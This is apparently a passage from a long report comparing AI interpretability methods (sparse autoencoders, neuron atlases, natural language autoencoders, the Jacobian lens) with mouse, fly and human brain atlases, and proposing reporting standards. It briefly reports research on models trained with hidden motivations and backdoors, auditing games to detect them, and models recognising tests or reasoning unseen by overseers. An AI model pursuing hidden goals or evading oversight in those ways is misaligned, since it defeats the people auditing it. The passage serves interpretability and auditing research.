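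None of this carries over to a model retrained from scratch. Neuron 2,760 in the new model could do something different, and the old function might be elsewhere or divided among several neurons. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further, causes fewer problems because each neuron keeps its number. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model to find the source of implanted behaviours, such as backdoors. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had already learned. A developer could therefore keep using a neuron atlas through routine updates and report which entries had changed, but would need a new one for each new generation of models.

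Researchers can refer to the same neuron and still disagree about what it does. As the John neuron shows, a standard would need separate fields for what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds. It would also need to deal with weak activations, which tend to make a neuron's role look broader. Cammarata is somewhat against standardizing measurements across all neurons, because each has its own natural range. A developer could accommodate this by choosing and stating its own activation cut-off, while also reporting results at one cut-off common to every atlas.

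The neuron addresses in a complete atlas of a closed model would reveal how many layers the model has and how many neurons are in each. A feature browser need not reveal either number. Companies that keep their models' sizes secret may therefore be more reluctant to publish a neuron atlas than a feature browser.

### Methods that give no list of parts

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that describes activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

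‖h − R(V(h))‖²

by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, it became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers prevented this mainly by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

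In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the rhyme, the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description's rabbit references to mouse ones, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time. But the description also contained invented details, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says its researchers read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm their findings by other methods.

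The method did better than SAEs in an auditing game. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. AI auditors without access to the training data found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when they could read the method's descriptions, and in less than 3% when they could not, even with other interpretability tools. SAE features revealed individual habits, including the chocolate, but not the concept that linked them. So a list of a model's parts can leave out what an auditor is looking for, though this was one artificial case and auditors with the better tool still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

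Such a method is hard to turn into an atlas. The verbalizer chooses its words partly at random, so it can describe the same activation differently each time, and there are no entries to count or search. The verbalizer is also a modified copy of the whole model, so publishing one for a closed model would reveal something close to the model's weights. Anthropic used the method on several Claude models but released trained versions only for open models. kitft's *NLA Models*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has them for one layer each of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and 12B, and Qwen2.5 7B. Running them takes a lot of compute because they generate about 500 words or word pieces to describe each activation.

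The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, returns a ranked list of words instead. It estimates how a small change to an activation in the middle of the model would affect the final layer. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, gives the formulas, which in slightly simplified notation are:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The average covers many prompts and, for each token, includes the effects on that token and later ones. J is a table of numbers that translates an activation from a middle layer into the terms of the final layer. W_U is the table the model already uses to score possible next words. Norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

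Suppose activations have two numbers, and the final layer uses the first for "web" and the second for "spider". If the later layers swap the two numbers, J swaps them too. A middle activation of (2, 1) becomes (1, 2), and without the rescaling step, the lens gives "spider" 73% and "web" 27%. An older method that applied W_U directly to the middle activation would wrongly rank "web" first.

Neuronpedia offers lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B. A lens should be easier to reproduce than an SAE because it is an average over prompts, so two teams that use enough of the same prompts should get nearly the same lens. But a lens covers only part of what a model does. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using the representations the lens picks out, Claude still interacted normally but lost its more complex abilities. Fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly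 do not depend on those representations.

The lens has also already changed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add noise to the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a table to each group and combines the tables, mostly discarding groups that give poor results. It more reliably revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Someone who compared a July reading of one model with an October reading of another could mistake the effect of the improved lens for a difference between the models.

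| Method | What a reader gets | Is there a fixed list of parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Features with labels and examples | Only within one trained dictionary |
| Neurons | Units with descriptions and examples | Yes, for one set of weights |
| Natural language autoencoder | Sentences about one activation | No |
| Jacobian lens | Ranked words for one activation | No, only the model's vocabulary |

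### Would a standard come too early?

Developers' priorities have changed as quickly as the methods. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks. That December, the team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would try to solve safety problems directly and judge its progress by experiment. Neel Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which began with Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested.

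Anthropic announced its own change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. OpenAI may be moving in another direction. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

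This history is a good argument against requiring a particular unit. A rule written in June 2024, just after the Claude and GPT-4 maps, would probably have required SAE dictionaries. Google DeepMind reported negative results with them nine months later, and by the end of 2026 companies might have been training dictionaries mainly to comply with the rule.

This is a weaker argument against publishing anything at all. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month it announced its change of direction, and other researchers used the release to explain how Gemma detects injected thoughts. Developers can run any experiment on their own models, so a general catalogue may be less useful to them than to outsiders. If written reasoning is becoming less informative, outsiders need information about a model's internals more, whichever method produces it.

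Reporting rules could be settled now, even while the methods change. In the dispute over Qwen, the share of neurons needed at the same loss is 7.8%, 12% or 18%, depending on what is counted and ranked. A rule requiring developers to state what they counted, and which components they left alone, would have made the difference clear from the start. Similar rules could require them to identify the exact model and version of the method, list the layers they did not examine, and test descriptions against closely related text as well as random text. For a natural language autoencoder, a developer could report how many descriptions it sampled per activation and how many of the checkable claims in those descriptions were false.

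Such rules would make each report easier to judge, but they would not make a neuron atlas comparable with a collection of written descriptions. A standard could compare the two by testing what people can do with them. An outside body could plant hidden motivations in versions of several companies' models, give auditors whatever each company publishes, and count how often the auditors find them. The tests would be artificial and take a lot of work, and companies would have to let someone modify their models. But the score would keep its meaning if researchers changed units again, and Anthropic's auditing game has already produced such a score.

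## The Allen mouse brain atlases: how a field agreed on standards

Neuroscientists have also had to compare maps made by different methods. The Allen Institute for Brain Science began its first mouse brain atlas in 2003, with a $100 million donation from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. It has since mapped the mouse brain by gene activity, connections between regions, and cell type. Researchers can compare all three maps because the Institute put them in one coordinate system and kept older data usable as it improved that system.

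### One procedure for 20,000 genes

Almost every cell in a mouse carries the same genes, but each type of cell uses only some of them. A cell that uses a gene makes RNA copies of it. *Genome-wide atlas of gene expression in the adult mouse brain* (Lein, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2007) maps where cells in the adult brain make RNA from about 20,000 genes. The atlas uses in situ hybridization, in which a probe sticks to one gene's RNA in a thin slice of tissue and a stain makes the probe visible.

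Laboratories had typically made such images one gene at a time, with no common procedure. The Institute standardized nearly everything. According to *Analysis of Chaperone mRNA Expression in the Adult Mouse Brain*, it used 8-week-old male mice of one inbred strain, C57BL/6J, and cut their brains into slices 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) thick. The slices for each gene were spaced 200 micrometres apart, so each brain supplied eight interleaved sets. *Assessing the replicability of spatial gene expression using atlas data* counts 26,078 sets of images, which implies at least 3,260 mice.

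Software aligned every set with a reference atlas drawn for the project, detected the stained cells, and divided the brain into a grid of small cubes. It then gave each gene a score in each cube:

energy = (sum of the intensities of the stained pixels) / (number of pixels)

A cube scores 1 whether 50 of its 1,000 pixels have an intensity of 20 or 200 of them have an intensity of 5. Because the score can be the same for a few very active cells and many weakly active ones, the atlas also reports density and expression level separately. Developers of an AI atlas would have the same reason to report how often a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires.

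The common grid made the images searchable. Lein and colleagues started with three genes known to mark the cells that insulate nerve fibres, looked for genes with similar patterns, and found a large set of others active in the same cells. But coverage was uneven. According to *Automated identification of cell-type-specific genes in the mouse brain*, all of the roughly 20,000 genes have slices cut parallel to the side of the head, but only about 4,000 also have slices cut from front to back, and the selection favoured genes active in the cortex and hippocampus.

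### Building an average brain

The coordinate system, called the Allen Mouse Brain Common Coordinate Framework, consists of a reference image and region borders drawn on it. *The Allen Mouse Brain Common Coordinate Framework* (Wang, Ding et al., 2020) describes how the Institute made the third version.

The image is an average of 1,675 young adult brains, which the team had photographed at 100-micrometre intervals from front to back. Simply averaging the photographs would have produced a blur, because brains differ in shape. The team instead repeated two steps:

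1. Warp every brain to match the current template, and average the warped images.
2. Average the warps themselves, reverse the result, and apply it to the new image.

Suppose three brains of equal length have the same landmark at 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8 mm from the front, while the template has it at 4.0 mm. The first step moves all three landmarks to 4.0 mm, an average of 0.6 mm forward. The average image is then sharp, but its landmark is at the template's arbitrary position. Moving the landmark back by 0.6 mm puts it at 4.6 mm, the true average. The team repeated the process until further rounds made little difference.

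Adding a mirror image of every brain doubled the data to 3,350 sets and made the template symmetrical, so it can't show differences between the left and right sides. The photographs of different brains started at slightly different depths, so each 10-micrometre step from front to back had data from about 335 sets (3,350 × 10/100). The finished brain contains about 506 million voxels, which are cubes with 10-micrometre sides.

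Some structures are much clearer in the average than in any single brain. The small patches of cortex that process touch from the whiskers, for example, are clearer because every mouse has them in nearly the same place.

Anatomists then drew the borders of each region in three planes, using contrast in the template, several kinds of stain, tracers that follow nerve fibres, and mice with genetically labelled cells. Illustrators filled in the shapes, and the anatomists corrected gaps and overlaps until every voxel had exactly one label. The labels cover 43 areas of the cortex, 329 other grey-matter structures, 81 fibre tracts and 8 fluid-filled spaces. A voxel that lay between known structures and clearly belonged to none received the name of the larger region around it, such as "Hypothalamus".

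Much of this was expert judgement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the anatomists combined the evidence subjectively, and that nobody systematically checked the borders against individual brains.

### Placing a new brain on the map

A laboratory can use the framework for its own images by registering them, which means finding the position in the template that corresponds to each position in the new brain. In simplified form:

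y = Ax + t + u(x)

Here x is a position in the new brain and y is the matching position in the framework. A is a table of nine numbers that rotates and stretches the whole brain, t is a set of three numbers that shifts it, and u(x) is a correction that varies from place to place. Software usually finds A and t first, then adds u(x).

*The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* gives a typical example. The researchers reduced their images to a resolution of 25 micrometres and roughly aligned them with the framework. Free software then fitted the whole-brain adjustment at three scales and the local corrections at four, both from coarse to fine. After registration, a laboratory can count its labelled cells by region. It can also reverse the calculation to draw the atlas's borders on the original image, which is necessary for measuring distances or volumes because warping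 changes them.

Registration is harder when the new images come from a different technique. *Topographic precision in sensory and motor corticostriatal projections varies across cell type* built an average from 78 of the study's own brains and used it as an intermediate step. The paper reports that this was more robust than matching each brain directly to the Allen template.

### What changed between versions

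| Version | Made for | Structures | Voxel size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gene-expression atlas | About 200, in one hemisphere | 200 micrometres |
| 2 | A map of connections | 860 | 100 micrometres |
| 3 | Large projects that need cellular detail | 658 | 10 micrometres |

The first version dates from 2005, according to the Allen Institute's *Allen Mouse Common Coordinate Framework and Reference Atlas* (2017). The borders in the first two versions came from drawings of a single brain in one plane, so they looked jagged from any other direction. For the third version, anatomists drew the structures in three dimensions, which took so much labour that it has fewer structures than the second. A researcher who relied on one of the missing structures would have had a reason not to upgrade.

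The team matched the new template's size and extent to the brain used for the earlier drawings, so the old coordinates and the software that depended on them continued to work. As a result, however, the new template is about 15% larger than the average of the brains that went into it, and it leaves out the front tip of the olfactory bulb and the back of the cerebellum and medulla.

Older measurements lost some precision in the move to version 3. *Whole-brain comparison of rodent and human brains using spatial transcriptomics* uses the gene-expression data in version 3 coordinates, on a 200-micrometre grid. Wang and colleagues caution against treating the original gene images as accurate to 10 micrometres, because the Institute did not register them directly to version 3.

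The Institute also released version 3 in stages. *Enhanced and unified anatomical labeling for a common mouse brain atlas* dates the reference image to 2015, and the Allen Institute (2016) announced the finished map of the cortex the following October. The borders have kept changing. *DeMBA*, an atlas of the developing mouse brain, uses both the 2017 and the 2022 editions, and the later one has more detail in the hippocampus and olfactory bulb. A paper that cites only "version 3" therefore leaves readers unsure which borders it used. An AI atlas would have the same problem if its version number covered the dictionary but not the labels.

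### Sorting four million cells

The BRAIN Initiative, a US government research programme, set up a network of laboratories to take a census of brain cells. The network published its atlas of the whole mouse brain in 2023. For *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) separated brain tissue from 317 mice into single cells and measured the RNA in about 7 million of them, of which about 4 million passed strict quality checks.

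Software grouped cells with similar RNA and kept splitting the groups as long as roughly eight or more genes clearly distinguished every pair. The result has four levels:

| Level | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Class | 34 |
| Subclass | 338 |
| Supertype | 1,201 |
| Cluster | 5,322 |

The name of a subclass describes its members. In "094 SCH Six6 Cdc14a Gaba", after the number, SCH is the region (the suprachiasmatic nucleus, which acts as the brain's daily clock), Six6 and Cdc14a are characteristic genes, and Gaba is the chemical the cells use to signal.

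The upper levels of the hierarchy depend partly on the researchers' choices. They built the hierarchy from 534 genes that control other genes, because the result agreed better with existing knowledge than a hierarchy built from all 8,460 marker genes. The first automatic version had 48 classes and 240 subclasses, which the researchers adjusted by hand to 34 classes and 338 subclasses.

Yao and colleagues tested their classification by withholding a fifth of the cells at a time and assigning them again. The median accuracy was 87% for clusters and 98% for subclasses. The median cluster had cells from 14 mice, and only 23 clusters had cells from fewer than four, so few clusters could be peculiarities of one animal.

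A separate experiment also tested the grouping against location. The researchers measured 500 genes in about 4.3 million cells still in place in slices of one brain, and registered the slices to the framework. Every subclass had its own characteristic location, although the grouping had relied on RNA. This is good evidence that the subclasses are real, but it is not fully independent, because the researchers looked at the locations while making their manual adjustments. They also warn that some clusters, the lowest level of the grouping, may not be true cell types.

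The AI dictionaries described earlier mostly lack a test like this. A comparable test would group features by the text that activates them, then check whether features in the same group also have similar effects on the model's output.

### Names, identifiers and matching tools

Studies of brain cells used to invent their own labels, such as "interneuron 1", which meant nothing outside the paper. Miller, Gouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain*, proposed a convention modelled on the way geneticists track genes through successive versions of the genome. Two of their entries show how it works:

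| Field | Human entry | Mouse entry |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | CCN201912131 | CCN202002013 |
| Identifier | CS201912131_40 | CS202002013_28 |
| Name in its own study | Inh L1-6 SST NPY | Sst Chodl |
| Shared name | Sst Chodl | Sst Chodl |

The taxonomy number consists of a date and a counter, so the human taxonomy is number 1 from 13 December 2019. The identifier adds the entry's number within that taxonomy. An identifier always refers to the same group of cells, and a revised taxonomy gets new identifiers. The shared name connects the two entries, and researchers assign it only after a separate analysis has matched them. Other fields record who chose a name and which publication supports it.

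The shared name can also stay blank. One human taxonomy, based on chemical marks on DNA, has a single entry that covers this cell type and several others, so Miller and colleagues gave that entry no shared name and listed the corresponding entries instead. This is a useful precedent for AI atlases, where many features in one dictionary have no counterpart in another.

Researchers can place new cells in the 2023 taxonomy by uploading their data to MapMyCells, a free tool. The matching method described by Yao and colleagues compares a cell with the average of each class, picks the nearest, and repeats this among the subclasses and then the clusters. To measure confidence, the method can run 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the marker genes. If 93 runs end at the same cluster, the cell has a mapping probability of 0.93.

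A method that always picks the nearest type will assign one even to a cell unlike any in the atlas, so a high probability does not prove that the cell belongs to a known type. A tool that matched AI features to a reference catalogue this way would have the same weakness and should therefore also report how close the nearest match is.

Even with stable identifiers, researchers still have to translate between taxonomies. *Annotation Comparison Explorer (ACE)* reports that the Allen Institute receives many questions about how cell types from its early, widely used studies of the cortex correspond to those in its newer atlases. The ACE tool now includes translation tables to help answer them.

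### Why laboratories adopted the framework

A single organization, the Allen Institute, produced most of the essential parts. It made the gene-expression atlas and the framework, proposed the naming convention and led the whole-brain cell atlas, so it could make them fit together without first negotiating with rivals.

Public funding extended the framework's influence. *A guide to the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network data ecosystem* says the network maps its mouse data to the framework, which EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure, also uses as its mouse reference. It is less clear how much of this adoption came from grant conditions and how much from convenience. Joint work helped too. Miller and colleagues considered one taxonomy of the motor cortex a suitable reference partly because many laboratories in the network had worked on it and accepted the result.

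The framework was also free and came with software. As early as 2008, *Exploration and visualization of gene expression with neuroanatomy* (Lau, Ng and colleagues) described a viewer that displayed the gene data in three dimensions alongside 179 brain structures. Printed atlases are less convenient because researchers may need the publisher's permission to reuse their images, according to *A neuroscientist's guide to using murine brain atlases*.

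The field agreed on coordinates but not on the names or borders of brain regions. The primary visual cortex is "VISp" in the Allen atlas and "V1" in the other widely used mouse atlas, by Franklin and Paxinos. A translation table can match the names, but sometimes the borders differ too. The Franklin and Paxinos atlas divides the interpeduncular nucleus, a small midbrain structure, into seven parts. The older Allen atlas did not divide it at all, and version 3 of the framework divides it into eight. No table can convert a cell count for one of seven parts into a count for one of eight, so researchers would have to go back to the positions of the cells.

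The rival atlas also survives because surgeons can use it to aim an electrode or an injection. They can't do this with the framework because, according to Wang and colleagues, the position of its template relative to landmarks on the skull is unknown. A standard for AI atlases could meet similar resistance if it suited outside auditors but not the engineers who work on the models.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

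By 2025 the framework was the usual reference for mouse brain research, and researchers outside the Institute were filling its gaps. *An extended and improved CCFv3 annotation and Nissl atlas* calls it a standard for the field and extends its labels to the entire brain. Outsiders could improve the template and borders without starting over because the Institute had published them.

The cell census has moved on to comparing species. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia*, from 2026, presents one consensus taxonomy for humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that contain roughly 200 million neurons in humans. The researchers agreed on terms, marker genes and levels of grouping across all four species, but only for this part of the brain.

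### How far the comparison with AI holds

| In the mouse atlases | Possible counterpart in an AI atlas | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The same procedure for every gene | The same passages and measurements for every model | Models split text into tokens differently |
| An average template | A reference space for several models | Separately trained models have no common layout |
| An average of one laboratory's own brains as an intermediate step | A reference for one developer's models, linked to a common one | Errors in the two steps can add up |
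| A broad region name for voxels that fit nowhere else | A broad category for features without a reliable label | Developers would have to agree on the categories |
| The number of mice behind each cluster | The number of retrainings in which a feature recurs | Each retraining takes more compute |
| A permanent identifier and an optional shared name | A feature number and an optional shared name | Researchers have no agreed test for a match |

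The average template is the hardest of these to copy. Lein and colleagues could combine data from thousands of mice because animals of an inbred strain are almost genetically identical and their brains develop in nearly the same way. In the brains that Wang and colleagues averaged, total volume typically varied by only about 5%. One template may not be enough even for mice. *In vivo microscopic voxel-based morphometry with a brain template* describes making a separate one for each of four inbred strains.

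Two separately trained models are much less alike than two mice of the same strain, and averaging them neuron by neuron would be like averaging the whisker area of one brain with the hearing area of another. Versions of a single model are more like mice of one strain, because their neurons keep the same numbers. A developer could therefore set up a common coordinate system now for one model and its updates, but not one shared with a competitor's models.

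The cell taxonomies are a better precedent than the framework for comparing models from different developers. Human and mouse brains differ greatly in size and shape, but researchers can match their cell types by comparing the activity of genes that both species have. Researchers could similarly match features across models by comparing which passages activate them.

Such matching would probably work for some features and fail for others. When Miller and colleagues applied their convention to turtles, whose ancestors separated from those of mammals about 320 million years ago, they could match support cells and many of the inhibitory neurons. They assigned the main excitatory neurons no shared names beyond the broadest category. A frontier model's newest features might likewise have no counterpart in older models, and a standard that allowed blank entries would show those gaps.

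AI developers would also have to reach agreement differently. The Allen Institute is a non-profit, and laboratories gave up little by adopting its reference. Frontier developers compete with each other and might not accept a reference that a rival controls, so a neutral organization would probably have to build one on open-weight models. Developers of closed models may also be unwilling to upload activations to a matching tool, but they could run the tool themselves and publish only the matches and confidence scores.

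## Fly and human brain maps: does one individual's map fit another?

The mouse reference space averages animals that are almost genetically identical and compares them region by region. Fruit flies can be compared neuron by neuron, because researchers have traced the neurons and connections in several fly brains to produce wiring diagrams called connectomes. Almost every neuron in one fly has a counterpart in another, but many of the categories that researchers based on a single fly have no counterpart in other flies.

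### A third of the types did not reappear

The first large connectome of an adult fly brain, the hemibrain, covers about half the brain of one female. Researchers sorted its neurons by shape into 5,235 types, about 90% of them new. A later project, FlyWire, mapped the whole brain of another female, which has 139,255 neurons. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used FlyWire to test the hemibrain's types.

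The researchers predicted that if a hemibrain cell type was real, a distinct group of cells with the same properties should appear on both sides of the FlyWire brain. Software warped the hemibrain's neurons into FlyWire's coordinates and scored how closely their shapes matched those of FlyWire's neurons. The researchers then reviewed the best candidates by eye and used the neurons' connections to settle difficult cases.

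| Result | Hemibrain types | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Found unambiguously | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found after merging or splitting types | 664 | 13% |
| Not reliably found | 1,651 | 32% |

From a sample checked by hand, the researchers estimated that 99% of the hemibrain's neurons have a very similar neuron in FlyWire. The trouble was mostly that the boundaries between types were unclear. Where several hemibrain types looked alike, one FlyWire neuron could match two or three of them. Retrained AI dictionaries have a similar problem when they cover the same region of activation space but divide it into different features.

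Some matches failed because the hemibrain cuts off neurons at its edge, and whole neurons were much easier to match. Schlegel and colleagues think most of the missing types do not recur reliably from fly to fly, though they acknowledge that this is hard to prove and that closer inspection might recover a few.

Merging cell types that were split too finely doesn't always correct them. The hemibrain team split types when in doubt, reasoning that others could easily merge them later. But when Schlegel and colleagues re-sorted 897 neurons from one navigation centre from scratch, using all three hemispheres (two from FlyWire and one from the hemibrain), they got 114 types instead of 146. About a third of the types contained neurons from several old types, regrouped in new ways, so merging alone would not have produced them. A developer that published a very fine-grained AI dictionary therefore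 couldn't assume that users would get sound broad categories by merging its entries.

### A definition that requires a second brain

Schlegel and colleagues responded by redefining a cell type as a group of neurons that each resemble neurons in another brain more closely than they resemble any other neuron in their own brain.

Suppose that a single number describes each neuron's shape and connections. Brain A has neurons at 10 and 14, and brain B has neurons at 11 and 15. Each neuron is 1 unit from its counterpart in the other brain and 4 units from the other neuron in its own brain, so there are two types. Now suppose that brain A has neurons at 10 and 11, and brain B has neurons at 13 and 14. Each neuron is closest to the other neuron in its own brain. A researcher with only brain A might have named two types, but the second brain doesn't support the split, so all four neurons belong to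 one type.

Software arranges the neurons from all three hemispheres in a tree by similarity, then searches for the smallest branches that contain neurons from every hemisphere in roughly equal numbers. This can also reveal distinctions that the original researchers missed. For example, the type AOTU063 has six neurons of much the same shape in each hemisphere, but their connections divide them into two groups that are equally large in each hemisphere.

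The researchers did not test all 8,453 types in the completed atlas in the same way. Of these, 3,643 come from the hemibrain comparison. Another 4,581 are new, mostly from regions that the hemibrain doesn't cover, so the researchers often could compare only the left and right sides of one brain. To see how much this mattered, they took groups of neurons found in all three hemispheres and compared the types they got from two hemispheres with those from three. About 70% of the types stayed the same or changed only slightly when the third was added.

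Comparing the two sides of one brain is a weaker test than comparing two animals, because the two sides share their genes and history. For example, FlyWire has 2,580 Kenyon cells, which flies need for memory, on the left and 2,597 on the right, while the hemibrain, from another fly, has 1,917 on its one side. Someone who had seen only FlyWire would have thought the number was almost fixed. The difference between the flies may come partly from diet, since a shortage of protein in larvae can increase the number of one kind of Kenyon cell.

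Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the brain and nerve cord of a third fly, a male, and matched them with the earlier maps. They revised the types of about 4% of FlyWire neurons, whereas the earlier comparison had led to revisions of over 44% of hemibrain types. The first figure is a share of neurons and the second a share of types, so they aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is probably large. Type names still differ between maps, so the male atlas lists each neuron's type in the other maps alongside its own.

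Connections between cell types recur less reliably across flies than the cell types themselves. Schlegel and colleagues found only 53% of the hemibrain's type-to-type connections in FlyWire. Connections with more than ten synapses (the contact points between neurons) reappeared over 90% of the time. These strong connections make up 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses. An AI atlas that listed links between features could report how strong a link must be before it usually recurs. Schlegel and colleagues caution that weaker connections in the fly may still matter, and the same may be true of weaker links in an AI model.

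### Applying the rule to AI features

A standard could admit a feature to an atlas only if it reappeared in a second training run. In the toy dictionaries used earlier to explain matching, the first run learned d1 for bridges and d2 for San Francisco, and the second learned e1 and e2. The bridge feature would qualify under a simple version of the fly rule. d1 and e1 have a similarity of 0.96, and each is the other's best match. Each is also closer to the other than to its neighbour in its own dictionary (the similarity is 0.60 between d1 and d2, and 0.80 between e1 and e2).

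The best match for d2 is also e1, with a similarity of 0.80, but e1 has a closer match, so the San Francisco feature is left out. One-to-one matching with a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted both features by pairing d1 with e2 and d2 with e1. A standard would therefore have to specify the matching rule as well as the number of runs.

With real dictionaries, such a rule could remove most of the entries. In the Llama experiment described earlier, about 70% of features had no match in a second run. Rare features would be the most likely to be removed, including some that safety researchers might want to see. The fly researchers instead kept uncertain types and marked them. They gave new types provisional numbers such as CB0001, and where they could not reproduce a split, they joined the old names, as in "SIP078,SIP080". An AI atlas could likewise include features that did not recur and mark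 them as uncertain.

Requiring a feature to reappear in a second *model* would be riskier, because it would leave out real features that only one model has. The final version of the male fly study, published in 2026, lists 8,069 cell types that are alike in both sexes, 138 that differ between them, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females. A rule that admitted only types found in both sexes would have excluded 360 real types, including the P1 neurons, which promote courtship song and aggression in males. Likewise, a backdoor or a hidden motivation may exist in only one AI model, and an auditor would want to find its features more than almost any others.

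Berg and colleagues could identify sex-specific types with some confidence because they had matched about 96% of the neurons in the male brain to counterparts in a female one. They also had independent evidence, since the neurons that differed between the sexes were largely the ones that use two genes known to control sexual development. AI researchers have neither advantage yet. When most features lack a match, a missing counterpart could mean that a feature is unique to one model, or that the other model has it too but its dictionary does not include it.

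### From one human brain to many

Nobody can yet match human brains neuron by neuron, so researchers compare areas of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Korbinian Brodmann drew the best-known map of these areas by hand and published it in 1909. *Brain Structure and Function*, a retrospective on a journal's first 15 years, lists several weaknesses of such classical maps. They left out the part of the cortex hidden inside the folds, about two thirds of its surface, and gave no information about differences between people.

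Jean Talairach's atlas, which brain-imaging researchers adopted as their early standard, was also based on one person's brain. According to Bohland, Bokil and colleagues (2009), in *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem*, it shows a single hemisphere from the body of a 60-year-old woman. Its makers assigned Brodmann's area numbers by comparing the brain with his drawings, without examining the tissue under a microscope. Researchers used the atlas widely because it gave them a common set of coordinates, even though the brain was not representative.

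Later templates average many scans, either of one person or of different people. Colin27, a popular template, averages 27 scans of the same person. The averaging removes noise and gives a very sharp picture, but only of that person's brain. Similarly, measuring one AI model on more text makes its atlas more precise but no more typical of other models.

An average also hides how much people differ, and probability maps restore that information. The Julich-Brain atlas is the main example. *Cytoarchitecture, intersubject variability, and 3D mapping of four new areas* describes how its makers add an area. They trace the area's borders in microscope images of slices from ten donated brains, rebuild it in three dimensions in each brain, and warp all ten versions into a common template. For every point x in the template, they then calculate

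p(area at x) = (number of brains in which x lies in the area) / 10

The atlas has such maps for more than 200 areas in each hemisphere, according to *Siibra*, which describes software for using it. To make a map with one label per point, the researchers assign each point to its most probable area. This can hide a lot of variation between brains. If a point lies in area A in four brains, in area B in three and in area C in three, the map labels it A, although it lay in a different area in six of the ten brains.

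Ten brains are also a small sample. An area that covers a given point in none of them could still cover it in up to about 26% of people, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of finding no case in ten brains (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A developer could make a similar map for AI features by running passages through ten retrained dictionaries and reporting, for each passage, how many had an active feature with a given meaning. Readers would then see on which passages the dictionaries differed, and not just how often a feature recurred overall. But someone would first have to decide which features had the same meaning, and errors in that step would affect the percentages.

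### 180 areas, and the people who differ

Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) drew the map in *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex* from scans of 210 healthy adults aged 22 to 35, then tested it on another 210 who were not related to the first group. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study.

The researchers combined measurements of the cortex's thickness, its myelin content (myelin is the insulation around nerve fibres), its activity during seven tasks, and its patterns of activity at rest. They used an algorithm to look for places where these measurements changed abruptly. Two neuroanatomists then reviewed the possible borders. In nearly all cases, they accepted a border only if at least two independent measurements changed there and a similar border appeared in the other hemisphere. The resulting map has 180 areas in each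 hemisphere, 97 of them new. In the second group, 96% of the borders still separated areas that differed strongly in at least two kinds of measurement.

They also trained a program to recognize each area by its combination of properties, so that it could find an area that was out of place. It detected 98.0% of the areas in the people used for training and 96.6% in the new group, missing about 12 of the 360 areas in the average new person's cortex. The detection rate for some areas was lower, with a minimum of 73%. The program could not discover an area outside its list of 180, so a high detection rate does not show that the list is complete.

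Area 55b, which is active when people listen to stories, shows why it is useful to search for an area by its properties. In the left hemisphere, 89% of the first group had it in the usual place, between two areas involved in eye movement. In 4% it had shifted upwards, and in 6% the two eye-movement areas met and split it in two. No smooth warping of the average map could have produced the split version. Repeat scans of people with these unusual layouts showed the same arrangement, so the layouts were not errors in the first scan.

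Maps of individuals were much less repeatable than maps of groups. The usual measure of agreement is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (area that both maps share) / (total area of the two maps)

On a scale where identical maps score 1, group maps from the two sets of 210 people scored 0.96, but two maps of the same person, made from separate scans, had a median score of only 0.72. Someone who saw only the group result would be too confident about a map of any one brain. Similarly, an AI developer could report agreement for individual dictionaries as well as for any average of them.

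Glasser and colleagues also checked which measurements the program needed. Without the task data, which took an hour per person to collect, it still detected 96.4% of the areas in the new group. Standard-setters could run the same kind of test before requiring an expensive measurement of every AI feature, leaving out one measurement at a time to see whether matching gets worse.

### Eight maps of the same brain

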